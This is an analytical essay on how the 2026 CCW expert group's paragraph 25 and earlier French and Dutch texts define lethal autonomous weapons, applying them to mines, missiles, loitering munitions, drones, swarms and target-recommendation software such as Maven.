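The text that delegates discussed on 5 September 2025 included both the word and the definition. In December the chair kept the word but dropped the definition, even though he had acknowledged in his background paper that several versions of "identification" were in circulation. He also kept a sentence that allows a weapon to count as a LAWS even if people set its target parameters. At the next session, in March 2026, supporters said that the restored word reflected the targeting process more accurately and fitted the principle of distinction. Critics feared that the text might now cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles.

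When a definition joins functions with "and", it covers only weapons that perform all of them, so a longer list covers fewer weapons. The table applies three versions of the wording to three weapons, on the assumption that identifying and selecting are separate acts.

| Weapon | Who identifies | Who selects | "identify and/or select, and engage" | "select and engage" | "identify, select and engage" |
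|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munition that searches the district for any radar of one type | weapon | weapon | covered | covered | covered |
| Missile salvo that chooses among ten trucks that analysts have identified as radars | people | weapon | covered | covered | not covered |
| Homing missile that finds the one truck an officer chose | weapon | person | covered | not covered | not covered |

Adding "identify" to the definition excludes the missile salvo, because people identified the targets. This exclusion may not matter much. Sari finds it hard to see how people could do all the identifying without in effect also choosing the targets. A more serious worry is that a state could have an operator click to confirm each identification without really checking it, and then argue that the weapon does not perform all three functions.

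The narrowing also depends on treating selecting and identifying as separate, as the table does. If selecting includes identifying, as the chair said in May 2025, any weapon that selects by itself also identifies by itself, and the last two columns cover the same weapons. Sari recommends returning to "select and engage", with "select" understood in this broad sense. That would remove the redundant "identify", but governments would still have to decide how much of the selecting a person can do before the weapon no longer counts as autonomous.

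Norway told the group on the morning of 31 August 2026 that accepting identification as a cumulative requirement in the three-part list had been "a big concession", according to the transcript by the United Nations (2026). It had agreed because of the sentence on target parameters, which became the first half of paragraph 25(a).

### Categories, convoys and scattered fighters

Two rules in paragraph 25(a) together amount to an answer to UNIDIR's dilemma. Under the parameters rule, a weapon stays within the characterization even if a person has programmed it with a set of potential targets or their characteristics. Loading a radar signature therefore does not count as selecting the truck. Under the exclusion, a weapon falls outside the characterization if the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or specific group of targets. This excludes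 a homing missile fired at a truck that an officer chose.

The exclusion closely resembles the American category of semi-autonomous weapons. When the chair introduced this part of the text in March 2026, it referred only to people choosing "the specific target(s)". By June it also covered a "group of targets", and in August he suggested adding "specific" before "group".

Pakistan's delegate said on 31 August that the reference to groups was risky because, in practice, people define groups of targets by their characteristics. If "all radars of this type in the district" is a specific group, the exclusion cancels the parameters rule, and the munition over the village is no longer a LAWS. Switzerland had a similar worry about an order to attack all tanks in a populated area over a long period. The ICRC, Switzerland, Austria and Norway preferred "group of specific targets", which would require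 people to determine the individual members.

The chair rejected this change for that reason. He argued that if people had to determine every member individually, the text could refer to specific targets without mentioning groups. Mexico wanted that wording and that afternoon proposed deleting "group of", according to the United Nations (2026) transcript.

Other governments objected instead to the parameters rule. China asked to delete it because it might cover missiles that do involve human intervention. Israel feared that "a set of potential targets" could be read as targets that a person had already selected, and wanted the rule to mention only the characteristics of potential targets. Pakistan had the opposite worry, that a category of targets would be mistaken for a specific group.

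The next morning, Norway gave examples of how it understood the two rules (United Nations, 2026, transcript). Norway would not count a weapon sent after an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate as a LAWS. Nor would it count one sent against "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", because the tanks are together in space and time, even though nobody has singled out each one. But it would count a weapon that an operator sends after enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield.

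The convoy example is helpful, but the scattered fighters are a strange case. If an operator sends three weapons, one after each fighter, the operator has determined a specific target for each weapon, so Norway would exclude all three. If the operator gives all three names to one weapon, Norway would include it, although a person has chosen the same people. A long search over a wide area may well deserve stricter rules, but because of how the weapon operates, not because of who selected the targets.

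Shortly before adoption on 4 September, the chair read out an understanding of the phrase, recorded in the United Nations transcript. A specific group is one that the people responsible for the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system itself determines what to engage within a category or class, the parameters rule applies, so the weapon remains a LAWS.

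This largely meets Pakistan's concern. "All radars of this type in the district" is a class, and a weapon that searches for any member of it remains a LAWS. Norway's convoy is a particular formation, so a weapon sent against it falls under the exclusion. But the chair did not say that members of a group have to be close together, so his wording also seems to exclude the weapon sent after A, B and C, contrary to Norway's reading.

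### Moment, timing or circumstances

Brazil raised a different objection to the exclusion. The exclusion was meant for fire-and-forget weapons, which fly for a short time, so the operator has a good idea of the conditions in which they will strike. A loitering munition might search for one specific target for hours or days, while those conditions change completely. Brazil proposed that the exclusion apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

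Adding a condition makes the exclusion harder to meet, so the characterization covers more weapons. Nigeria, however, feared that the chair's version of the addition would broaden the exclusion. China warned that it would bring in many weapons that are not autonomous, a reading that fits the grammar better.

The chair's version, presented on the afternoon of 31 August, added "and the moment of engagement". The chair said this phrase addressed systems that lie dormant for a long time after people have set their targets. The United Kingdom objected that nobody determines the precise moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or even a precision-guided munition meets its target, and preferred "circumstances of engagement". Singapore made the same objection about missiles and torpedoes, whose targets move after launch, and suggested returning to the text without any such condition.

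By the following morning there were several alternatives. The United States had proposed "timing of attack", which Japan supported as concise and easy to understand. Germany, Norway, Canada, Denmark, Greece and South Africa accepted or leaned towards the British wording. Singapore now objected to that wording too, because an operator can set limits for a mission but cannot "determine" the weather or what an enemy does. It suggested that people should "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". South Korea agreed, but Brazil replied that this would defeat the purpose of the addition.

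China argued that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their users cannot know in advance when they will go off. It wanted the phrase deleted unless the moment of engagement was treated as a factor that states may consider, depending on the operational context, rather than as a precondition for exclusion. Israel also wanted the phrase deleted. It thought the essential question was who determines the target, and that a person who has done so has already made the critical judgement. It was still considering the British and American alternatives, but thought "circumstances" would be too broad without a qualifier.

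The choice of word makes a real difference. Suppose an officer picks out one radar truck by its licence plate and sends a munition that may search for it for two days:

- Under "moment", the munition is a LAWS, but so is an ordinary torpedo.
- Under "timing", the officer could perhaps escape the characterization by specifying the two-day window.
- Under "circumstances", the munition is probably a LAWS, because the officer cannot know what will be around the truck tomorrow.
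- Under Singapore's wording, the officer only has to think about what is likely to be there.

"Circumstances" fits Brazil's concern best, although it leaves open how much an operator has to know.

Israel is right that the officer selected the truck, whether the munition arrives in one minute or in two days. But the choice can become outdated, for instance if the truck parks beside a school or its crew surrenders. Brazil's case is therefore about whether the officer still has control. Norway had suggested dealing with long-running systems in the operational rules of a future instrument, which would be the more logical place. But those rules apply only to weapons within the characterization, so an exclusion that ignores time would leave the long search outside them, though the general law of war would still apply.

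### How much remains unclear

The main distinction in paragraph 25(a) is now reasonably clear. A person selects a target by picking out a particular object, not by naming a type of target. That resolves UNIDIR's dilemma for most weapons, provided governments accept the chair's explanation, which is in the meeting record but not in the paragraph.

Whether a long search for a single target counts as autonomous is less settled. The chair explains what a specific group is but does not mention moment, timing or circumstances. A government that wants to treat a two-day search as autonomous will have to argue for that reading without relying on his explanation.

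Groups can also change after someone has determined them. If the convoy scatters when the first missile hits, a weapon pursuing the remaining tanks looks much more like one searching for a category of target. If a civilian lorry joins the convoy, the weapon has to distinguish it from the tanks, although nobody has chosen the individual vehicles. The ICRC's wording would handle both cases better, because the operator would have to determine each tank.

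The exclusion is also hard for legal reviewers to apply, because they examine a weapon before anyone has chosen a target for it and cannot know whether a particular attack will qualify. A munition that can search for either one specified truck or any radar in a district would count as a LAWS in some attacks but not in others. The cautious course is to review it as a LAWS, since somebody may eventually use it to search for a category of target.

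## What counts as attacking a target

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what counts as an attack and what counts as human intervention in one. When the munition over the village dives on a truck and explodes, it has attacked the truck by anyone's definition. It is less clear whether jamming a radar without damaging it is an attack, or destroying one that nobody is operating. It is also less clear whether a person intervenes if they have to approve the dive, or if they have ten seconds to forbid it.

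### Attack and engage

"Neutralize" is the broadest of the verbs the ICRC uses to explain "attack" (use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy). For example, a jammer that blinds a radar neutralizes it without physical contact.

Humanitarian law defines attacks more narrowly. Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, they are "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down a missile with a naval gun is therefore an attack, even though the crew would call it defence. The rules on distinction and proportionality apply to attacks, as do most of the rules on precautions. If jamming the radar is not an attack, the commander must still take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage.

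"Engage", the word used in the Pentagon's directive and in paragraph 25, is a military term that usually means firing on an enemy, but its limits are uncertain. When the GGE discussed excluding weapons if people had determined the "moment of engagement", Japan's delegate questioned what engagement means and covers, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September 2026. Brazil thought that the American alternative, "attack", might be clearer. The American delegate said that any use of a LAWS is an attack under humanitarian law. This is clearly true of a weapon that fires or explodes, but doubtful for one that only jams.

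### Equipment, injuries, jamming and cyber operations

A munition that destroys an unattended radar attacks it in the ICRC's sense and engages it in the American sense, and its use is an act of violence under Article 49. Only a definition that also required a death would exclude the munition.

The same is true of a drone that fires rubber bullets at people. Armed forces and police call such weapons "less-lethal" because they sometimes kill, so a definition that mentions death has to specify how likely death must be.

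The definitions differ on whether jamming counts as an attack. It fits the word "neutralize" in the ICRC's definition, but lawyers have not traditionally treated the jamming of radio communications as an attack under Article 49. Jamming that makes an aircraft crash would be harder to exempt. In the United States, the 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive exempted autonomous weapons from its special senior review if they used only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, "such as some forms of electronic attack". An automatic jammer could therefore count as an autonomous weapon under American policy, though one that caused little concern.

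Cyber operations are the most disputed case. Suppose a program searches enemy networks and disables every computer that appears to control a radar. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, counts an operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Its experts disagreed about whether a computer that merely stops working is damaged. The ICRC considers an operation designed to disable a computer an attack. The Pentagon's directive does not address this question because it excludes cyberspace capabilities.

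A drawback of a broad meaning is that it includes many devices that few people would call weapons. But a program that disables computers can misidentify its target just as a munition can, and if it shuts down a hospital's network by mistake, patients may die.

### The argument over lethality

Delegations had disagreed for years about what "lethal" adds to the name LAWS. On the morning of 31 August 2026, five governments asked for the characterization itself to include lethality, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia proposed "causing death to a person", because the draft would otherwise cover strikes that only damaged infrastructure, and Russia considered those outside the group's mandate. China wanted the text to say that LAWS are designed to kill people and capable of doing so. The United States, India and Israel preferred "with lethal force". India added that if the group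 accepted those words, it could do without paragraph 25(b), which keeps a weapon in the characterization even when its use kills nobody.

France and Austria replied that humanitarian law has no category of lethality. Norway said that "lethal" describes at most a weapon's capacity, not its effect, and that it would be impractical to have to fire a weapon and see whether it killed anyone before deciding whether it was a LAWS. China's wording, which tests whether designers meant a weapon to kill people, would limit the characterization to anti-personnel systems. Norway pointed out that most weapons are designed to produce a physical effect that users can apply to various ends.

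That objection is convincing, because the maker of the radar-hunting munition can truthfully say it designed the munition to destroy radars, even though radars usually have crews.

The chair nevertheless added "with lethal force" to the opening sentence that afternoon. The next morning, Israel welcomed the addition and Greece called lethality a crucial element. Japan supported it too, agreeing with an explanation Britain had given the day before. Japan said that the words, read together with 25(b), did not limit the characterization to weapons whose use kills someone. Germany could accept the addition as long as 25(b) stayed as it was.

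Belgium thought the phrase did add a criterion and could exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. Its delegate said Belgium had already made a major concession by accepting "lethal" in the name. Denmark feared the phrase would create ambiguity and exclude weapons that belonged in the characterization, but promised not to block consensus. Norway was also not in favour.

All three were willing to accept "with force" instead. Belgium and Norway attributed this compromise to Switzerland, and Denmark attributed it to Ireland. Canada also preferred this wording, which it considered clearer and closer to humanitarian law. Belgium remarked that any weapon implies a use of force, so the words would change very little. The sceptics could therefore accept them easily, but they would not satisfy a government that wanted the text to mention killing. The chair closed the discussion by suggesting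 that the text could instead describe the potential effect of the engagement.

### What the adopted wording covers

The group took that course. Paragraph 25, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, covers a combination capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". This wording is closer to Russia's proposal than to "with lethal force" because it refers to a result. On its own, it could be read as excluding every strike that kills nobody, which Norway had warned against.

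Two other parts of the text prevent this. The characterization is based on capability, so a weapon only has to be able to kill. Paragraph 25(b) deals with how people use it. In the CCW GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, that paragraph gave damaging or destroying objects and causing injury as examples of uses that do not exclude a weapon. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said shortly before adoption that the opening sentence and 25(b) form a single package, and that any use of a system with the required capability is included.

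The munition over the village is therefore a LAWS even when it destroys an unattended radar, because it could kill the crew of another radar. A weapon that attacks only buildings also qualifies if people may be inside, because the person killed does not have to be the target.

A system that cannot kill anyone is excluded, however independently it works. This probably rules out a jammer that only blinds radars and a program that only disables the radars' computers, so Belgium was partly right. Paragraph 25(b) does not change this, because it concerns harmless uses of a weapon that can kill.

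The word "lethal" is hard to apply when death is possible but unlikely or indirect, as with a rubber bullet or a cyber operation that cuts the power to a hospital. If any conceivable death were enough, the word would exclude almost nothing, but requiring death to be the normal result would exclude less-lethal weapons and perhaps some small interceptors that ram other drones. A sensible middle course would be to count weapons that can kill someone directly when used in a foreseeable way, though the sentence does not require governments to read it like that.

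The ICRC's definition avoids these questions because it does not mention death. That is an advantage for anyone mainly concerned about machines choosing targets, since a weapon can choose targets badly whether or not it kills anyone.

### When a person stands between selection and attack

So far the munition has selected the truck and attacked it with nobody involved in between. Suppose instead that it sends a picture to an officer. The officer might have to approve each strike before the munition dives. Alternatively, the munition might signal which target it has selected and dive after ten seconds unless the officer vetoes the strike. Or it might give no signal, but the officer could switch it off at any time.

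Most task-based definitions refer to a weapon that acts "without intervention", so they treat a munition that cannot dive until an officer approves differently from one that dives unless an officer vetoes it. The approval is an intervention, because the attack would not happen without it. A veto that nobody uses is only an opportunity to intervene. Article 36 (2016) likewise distinguishes "timely human judgement and action" from "a potential for timely intervention".

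The table gives the result under four wordings, assuming that the munition finds and chooses the truck by itself.

| The officer's role | ICRC: "without human intervention" | Pentagon: "without further intervention by an operator" | Netherlands, 2017: "cannot be stopped by human intervention" | Paragraph 25: "without intervention by a human being operating the system" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must approve each strike | not autonomous | not autonomous | not autonomous | not a LAWS, if the munition cannot strike without approval |
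| Can veto a strike | autonomous | autonomous | not autonomous | LAWS |
| Can switch the munition off | autonomous | autonomous | not autonomous, if the switch works in time | LAWS |

The Dutch wording classifies weapons differently from the other three because it depends on whether a human could intervene, while the others depend on whether the weapon needs a human to intervene. The Pentagon's directive explicitly counts a weapon as autonomous even if operators can override it, provided that the weapon can select and engage targets without further input once activated.

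The best evidence of how paragraph 25 treats deactivation is the set of rules that the GGE drafted alongside it. The December 2025 draft recommended that LAWS have a means of timely deactivation. If having one were enough to take a weapon out of the characterization, a weapon that met this recommendation would no longer count as a LAWS, and none of the other rules would apply to it.

Under paragraph 25, the test is what the system is capable of, so it matters how the officer's approval is enforced. A munition with a lock that only the officer's approval can release cannot strike alone. If standing orders require the approval but the munition would dive without it, the munition can strike alone and counts as a LAWS. Two crews could therefore follow identical procedures with weapons in different legal categories.

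The phrase "a human being operating the system" could also be read too narrowly. A commander in another building may approve a strike while a technician operates the munition. On a very literal reading, the commander's approval would not count as intervention, because the commander is not operating the system. It makes more sense to treat anyone whose approval the weapon needs as one of its operators.

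The distinction between approving an attack and being able to veto one is clear in principle. But if we use it to judge human control, as with the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop", a careless approver can be rated as having more control than an attentive supervisor.

Drawing the line between approval and veto still makes sense because, if the radio link fails or the officer falls asleep, a weapon that needs approval won't attack, while one subject to a veto will.

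### Software that recommends targets

Machines can also carry out every step before a person approves the attack. Suppose a program combines drone video, intercepted signals and satellite images of the district. It finds forty vehicles, identifies three as radar trucks and puts one at the top of a list. An officer approves it, and a battery fires a guided shell at its coordinates. The software has done most of what the ICRC counts as selecting a target. But a person ordered the attack, so neither the software nor the battery is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition.

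The American directive allows this arrangement. A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, point them out to operators and rank those already selected, as long as an operator controls the decision to select. Paragraph 25 leads to the same result, because the combination cannot engage without the officer. A government could also rely on the exclusion for specific targets, arguing that the officer determined the target by approving it. By that argument, an officer who approved a list of fifty trucks with one click would have determined fifty specific targets. France's delegate told the GGE that a system is not covered if a human, rather than the system, does the targeting, which leaves open how much of the targeting the human must do.

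This network differs from a LAWS in only one setting. If the battery fired at the target at the top of the list unless the officer objected, the network would fit the characterization, even though the software and the officer's information would be the same.

Maven, an American system supplied by the company Palantir, is a recent example. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike targets in the war with Iran. It reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (The Next Web, June 2026). If so, Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's, the Pentagon's or the GGE's wording.

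One strike in that war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026), press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei did not know what role Claude had played, if any, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. It would matter a great deal whether the software proposed the school as a target, what the reviewers saw and how long they spent on it. If they relied on an old record that described the building as military, the same mistake could have happened with a paper target list.

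The companies that supply the software have drawn the line in much the same place as the definitions. Anthropic prohibits the use of Claude for fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. The American government retaliated by designating the company a supply chain risk. The armed forces still went on using Claude in the war, and the ban on autonomous weapons did not stop them from using it to help choose targets.

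OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon reportedly forbids using its AI to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This prohibition may restrict very little, since American policy calls for appropriate judgment rather than control.

### Whether the definition should cover it

Critics can fairly object that a definition built on two critical functions leaves out software like Maven, which can raise the pace of attacks and introduce errors into the choice of targets. These are two of the main worries about autonomous weapons, and automation bias makes a person's approval a weak safeguard against either. A state could therefore have a person approve each attack, choose targets at nearly machine speed and still truthfully say that it has no autonomous weapons.

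One way to close the gap is to include the quality of human control in the definition. In 2016, Article 36 proposed treating LAWS as weapons with elements of autonomy but "without the necessary forms of human control". On 31 August 2026, Cuba's delegate made a related proposal, asking for meaningful human control to be a further condition of any exclusion. The delegate said that choosing a specific target during planning does not guarantee such control when the weapon later selects and engages it. Under such wording, a network whose officers approved everything automatically could count as a LAWS.

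But it would also make the category unstable, because the same software would count as an autonomous weapon or a planning tool depending on how tired the officers using it were. A lawyer reviewing the software before purchase could not say which rules applied. Extending the definition to all targeting software would avoid that problem but cover a great deal of ordinary equipment. India had already warned the GGE that the technological components in paragraph 25 are not weapons in themselves and have more peaceful uses than military ones.

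Defenders of the definition therefore reply that recommendation software is a matter for the rules on human control. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair listed the characterization and the requirement of control and human judgment as separate elements when presenting the report to the Review Conference's preparatory committee. On this view, a definition can identify the weapons while other rules determine how carefully a person must check a target. INHR, a non-governmental organisation that brings together experts from states with military AI, described to the GGE what such a check would involve. Its representative said that human control is about whether a person can understand, supervise and meaningfully direct the system, as well as whether that person can intervene.

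The reply is right about where the rule belongs, but the GGE's rules on control apply only to LAWS. If a network falls outside paragraph 25 because a person approves each strike, those rules do not apply to it either. The general law still requires the officer to do everything feasible to verify the target, whoever or whatever proposed it, but it does not specify how long the check should take or what the officer must see besides the recommendation.

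On the last day of negotiations, American and Russian diplomats removed the requirement that people review targets identified by AI. That requirement would have addressed the problem more directly. To cover a system like Maven, such a rule would have to apply to any attack in which software proposed the target, even if the weapon used was not autonomous.

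## Seven weapons judged by the three definitions

The three approaches differ most visibly when one definition of each kind is applied to the same weapons. France's technology-centred text of 2016 describes a future system that moves, adapts to its surroundings and fires without human validation or any link to the chain of command. The human-centred Dutch text of 2017 covers a weapon that selects and engages targets "matching certain predefined criteria" without human intervention, after people have deployed it knowing that they cannot stop the attack. Paragraph 25, the task-based text, covers weapons and components that together can, without operator intervention, identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect. It excludes attacks in which people determined the specific target or group of targets.

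All seven weapons work broadly as Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) describes. Sensors produce data about the surroundings, analysis of the data determines what the weapon does, and the weapon applies force if certain conditions are met. This happens within an "envelope" of time and space in which no human takes part. The weapons differ in how complex the conditions are, how large the envelope is, and whether a person has already chosen the object the weapon will hit.

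### Two weapons that wait

The anti-vehicle mine is the simplest of the seven to analyse. The most familiar type explodes when the load on its pressure plate exceeds a threshold that a person on foot does not usually reach. Other mines react to the magnetic disturbance from a steel hull or to vibrations in the ground. Some stand beside a road and fire a projectile at a passing vehicle. The envelope is a few metres wide but can last for years.

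France's definition does not cover the mine, because a mine neither moves nor adapts to its surroundings. The other two definitions are harder to apply, since both depend on whether a mine selects anything. Al Qubaisi (2025), in *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI*, counts anti-vehicle mines among today's defensive autonomous weapons because they function independently through a trigger. Sari describes selecting as choosing between alternatives, which suggests that a mine does not select, since it arguably only reacts to whatever arrives.

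That argument is convincing for a pressure mine, which cannot distinguish a tank from a loaded bus. It is less convincing for a mine that compares a vehicle's sound and vibration with stored patterns in order to attack tanks but not lorries. Such a mine selects between candidates, so paragraph 25 probably covers it. This is slightly perverse, because the rules for LAWS would then apply to the more discriminating mine and perhaps not to the cruder one.

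The exclusion for specific targets does not cover either mine, because soldiers who mine a road choose a category of target, "any vehicle on this road", and not the particular vehicle that will set off the explosion. With or without the words "moment of engagement", paragraph 25 covers mines that identify and select their targets and leaves out mines that do neither, so China's fear that those words would bring passively activated weapons into the definition seems misplaced. States that want to leave all mines to the CCW's existing protocol on them could use paragraph 25(c), which allows them to exclude particular types of system.

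The Dutch definition also does not specify whether the attack begins when soldiers lay the mine or when the vehicle reaches it. Nobody can stop an attack that begins when the vehicle arrives, but soldiers can still stop one that begins when they lay the mine, by lifting it or, with some models, switching it off remotely.

Phalanx, the naval gun, also waits for a target to come to it, but it analyses far more. One radar searches the sky around the ship, and a computer identifies which objects are moving fast enough, and in the right direction, to be a threat. A second radar then follows both the target and the gun's shells, so the computer can correct the aim while the gun fires. In automatic mode the gun goes through this whole cycle without any action by the crew.

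France's text does not cover Phalanx, because a crew supervises it. UNIDIR also lists "existing automatic systems" among those that France did not regard as LAWS. The Dutch text does not cover Phalanx either, because a sailor can order the gun to stop.

How useful that power is depends on the target. A missile flying at twice the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about three seconds, so a sailor who notices a mistake at that distance will probably be too late. The Dutch wording still gives a fairly clear answer, because it refers to what people understood when they deployed the weapon. A captain who switches Phalanx to automatic expects the crew to be able to switch it off again, even if they cannot interrupt a particular burst.

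Paragraph 25 covers Phalanx in this mode. The gun identifies, selects and engages targets without an operator, and "all incoming missiles" is a category, even if there are few of them. The gun also meets the "loss of life" wording, the only part in serious doubt. An anti-ship missile has nobody on board, but a gun that can shoot one down can also shoot down a crewed aircraft, and paragraph 25 requires only that capability.

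If the crew instead picks out one approaching aircraft and orders the gun to fire at it, the exclusion for specific targets applies. The gun can still act alone, but people have chosen the target of this attack. Changing the mode therefore changes the result under paragraph 25 but not under the French and Dutch texts.

### Two weapons that search

Some missiles are launched before their own sensors have found the target. The American AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile, is a common example. The pilot's radar finds an enemy aircraft and the pilot chooses to attack it. The missile flies towards the predicted meeting point, usually with corrections from the fighter. For the last part of the flight, it switches on its own radar to find the aircraft, locks on and steers into it.

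The missile falls outside the French definition because the pilot approved an attack on that aircraft, and because it is an existing automatic system. The link criterion does not settle the case, since the missile may have no link in its final seconds. Paragraph 25 also excludes the missile, because the pilot determined the specific target. The flight is short enough that the unresolved argument over the "moment" or "circumstances" of engagement makes little difference.

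The Dutch text has no such exclusion. Once the missile has its own lock, the pilot may be unable to call it back, and the missile searches for an object that matches criteria set in advance. It falls outside the definition only if "selects" means choosing the target initially, but not finding it again. That is the more natural reading, and the Dutch government probably did not want to call every missile of this kind autonomous, but the wording does not rule out the broader reading.

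Under that reading, the pilot's knowledge at launch matters more than the missile's design. A pilot can also fire such a missile without first locking on, so that it attacks the first suitable aircraft its radar detects. In that case, nobody has determined a specific target unless the pilot can already see that only one aircraft is ahead.

The munition over the village belongs to a type that has been on the market since the 1990s. Israel Aerospace Industries makes the best-known example, Harpy. Its crew programs it with the characteristics of enemy radars and sends it to a search area, where it circles and scans for their signals. When it detects a matching signal, it dives towards the source and explodes. A radar crew that switches off its transmitter in time may escape, so the people under attack have a better chance of stopping the munition than the crew that launched it.

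Harpy fits the Dutch definition closely, because people define the criteria and decide to deploy the munition but cannot intervene afterwards. UNIDIR thought the definition might cover very few systems, "such as swarms or autonomous submersibles without communications", but Harpy, a radar-hunting munition that cannot be recalled, already existed and meets it just as well. Harop, a later weapon from the same company, has a camera and a link through which an operator can choose a target or break off the attack. When Harop hunts radars by itself with that link working, it does the same job as Harpy, but the Dutch definition does not cover it.

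Paragraph 25 covers both weapons when they search for a type of radar, even if the one they hit is unattended. If analysts have already located a particular radar and the commander sends the munition to find and destroy only that one, the exclusion probably applies, though this is less certain if the search is long.

Harpy is hard to classify under France's definition. It has much of what France described, since it moves, strikes without human validation and has no link to its crew after launch. It does not learn, but France called learning only "most likely". Whether following a radar signal counts as adapting to the surroundings is debatable. The clearer reason for leaving Harpy out is that France said LAWS did not yet exist in 2016, when Harpy already did. That reason depends on France's claim about what existed at the time, not on any property an engineer could look for in the munition.

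### One drone with two orders

Small attack drones have made the distinction between finding a target and choosing one matter in daily practice. In the war in Ukraine, operators fly many of them by watching video from a camera in the nose. Jamming tends to cut the radio link near the target, just when the operator most needs it. A drone with machine vision can finish the attack without the link. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and an onboard computer finds the same vehicle in each video frame and steers the drone into it, even if the video no longer reaches the operator.

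Simple versions of this software follow a patch of the image without identifying what it shows. More capable versions contain a neural network that recognises types of vehicle. Only these versions could also be used to find and attack any tank in an area, so the drone has a recognition program installed in both of the attacks compared here.

If the operator marks one tank, France's text does not cover the attack, because a person validated the target and the drone had a link to the chain of command at least until then. The Dutch text probably does not cover it either, because the operator selected the tank, even though jamming may leave the operator unable to intervene over the last few hundred metres.

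Paragraph 25 also excludes this attack, but the reason depends on the drone. A drone that can only follow a patch of the image cannot identify or select anything, so it does not meet the criteria in the opening sentence and is never a LAWS. A drone with a recognition program meets those criteria because it can perform all three tasks. It falls outside the characterization only because the operator determined the specific target of this attack.

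It is less clear that the exclusion applies if the drone loses sight of the tank. Suppose smoke covers the road and, when it clears, the drone locks onto a similar vehicle nearby. If that is a tracking error, the operator still determined the target and the drone missed it, as a bomb might. If the drone is programmed to look for another vehicle of the same type, it has selected a target that the operator did not. Paragraph 25 does not cover such fallback instructions, so a cautious government would apply the exclusion only when the operator has switched them off.

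The operator could instead send the same drone to strike any tank in a given area. The drone flies a search pattern, compares the camera images with its learned model of a tank, and dives on the first good match. Sari uses nearly the same example, an instruction to find enemy vehicles that match certain parameters, to explain how autonomous weapons generally work. The drone may also be much less reliable in this role. UNIDIR warned in 2017 that a "frozen" system, one that no longer learns, may encounter something new to it and lack an adequate model of its surroundings. A tank under branches and netting, or a civilian digger on tracks, could be such a case.

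Paragraph 25 fairly clearly covers this attack. "Any tank" is a category, and the drone determines which member of it to strike. Limiting the attack to an area does not change that, since an area is not a group of targets. The exclusion would apply if the operator had sent the drone after one column of tanks on one road, as in Norway's convoy example in the United Nations transcript of 1 September. An attack by the same drone on the same tank would therefore fall inside the characterization if the operator had ordered a strike on "any tank east of the river", but not if the order was to strike "that convoy".

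Whether the Dutch definition covers the drone depends on whether the operator expects at launch to lose the radio link. If the operator watches the video and can call the drone back, the definition does not apply. If the operator launches it knowing that jamming will cut the link, the definition does apply, because people deployed the drone on the understanding that they could not stop it. If jamming comes as a surprise, the drone remains outside the definition on a literal reading, even though the operator can no longer stop the attack. Some drones in Ukraine avoid the problem by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect.

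France's definition is similarly unclear about the drone once jamming has cut its link. While the link works, the drone falls outside the definition, which requires "absolutely no link". After that, the drone moves, adapts its course and attacks with nobody validating the target. Unlike Harpy, a drone developed since 2016 could also be one of the future systems France had in mind. But this drone does not learn or set its own criteria, and the definition does not specify whether a broken link counts as no link.

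### A swarm that keeps learning

The last weapon is a hypothetical swarm of small armed drones that share what they detect, divide the work among themselves and keep changing their software during the mission. They communicate with one another but not with any human. Ettinger (2021) imagines a similar weapon, in which micro-drones with small explosive charges descend on a village to kill a list of specific enemies, deciding through a shared artificial intelligence. He presents this as a possible future use of Perdix, an American test project with swarming micro-drones. Perdix shows that engineers can make small drones fly and work together, but it is not evidence that anyone has built the armed, learning version.

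The swarm is the first of these weapons that France's definition covers. It moves and adapts, has no link to the chain of command and attacks without validation. It also learns and may be unpredictable, as France expected. UNIDIR rightly argues that the behaviour of the whole can be autonomous even if no single component is, which answers a government's possible objection that each drone is fairly simple.

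Paragraph 25 also deals well with a weapon made of many parts. EJIL: Talk! criticises the phrase "operating together" for making the boundaries of a weapon system fluid, but a swarm's boundaries are fluid, because its drones take over each other's roles as some crash. A narrower phrase might have let a government argue that no drone was necessary to the others.

The Dutch definition applies less clearly to the swarm, which is surprising because nobody can recall the swarm and UNIDIR named swarms as an example. The definition covers weapons whose targets match "certain predefined criteria". If the swarm learns only how to fly and search more efficiently, the criteria stay as people set them and the definition applies. If it learns that supply lorries often lead to tanks and starts attacking lorries, its targets no longer match those criteria. Read literally, the definition would then exclude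 the swarm just when it became most worrying. The Netherlands can hardly have intended this. It probably meant the phrase to describe how people retain influence over such weapons, but the phrase describes this poorly when a weapon can change the criteria itself.

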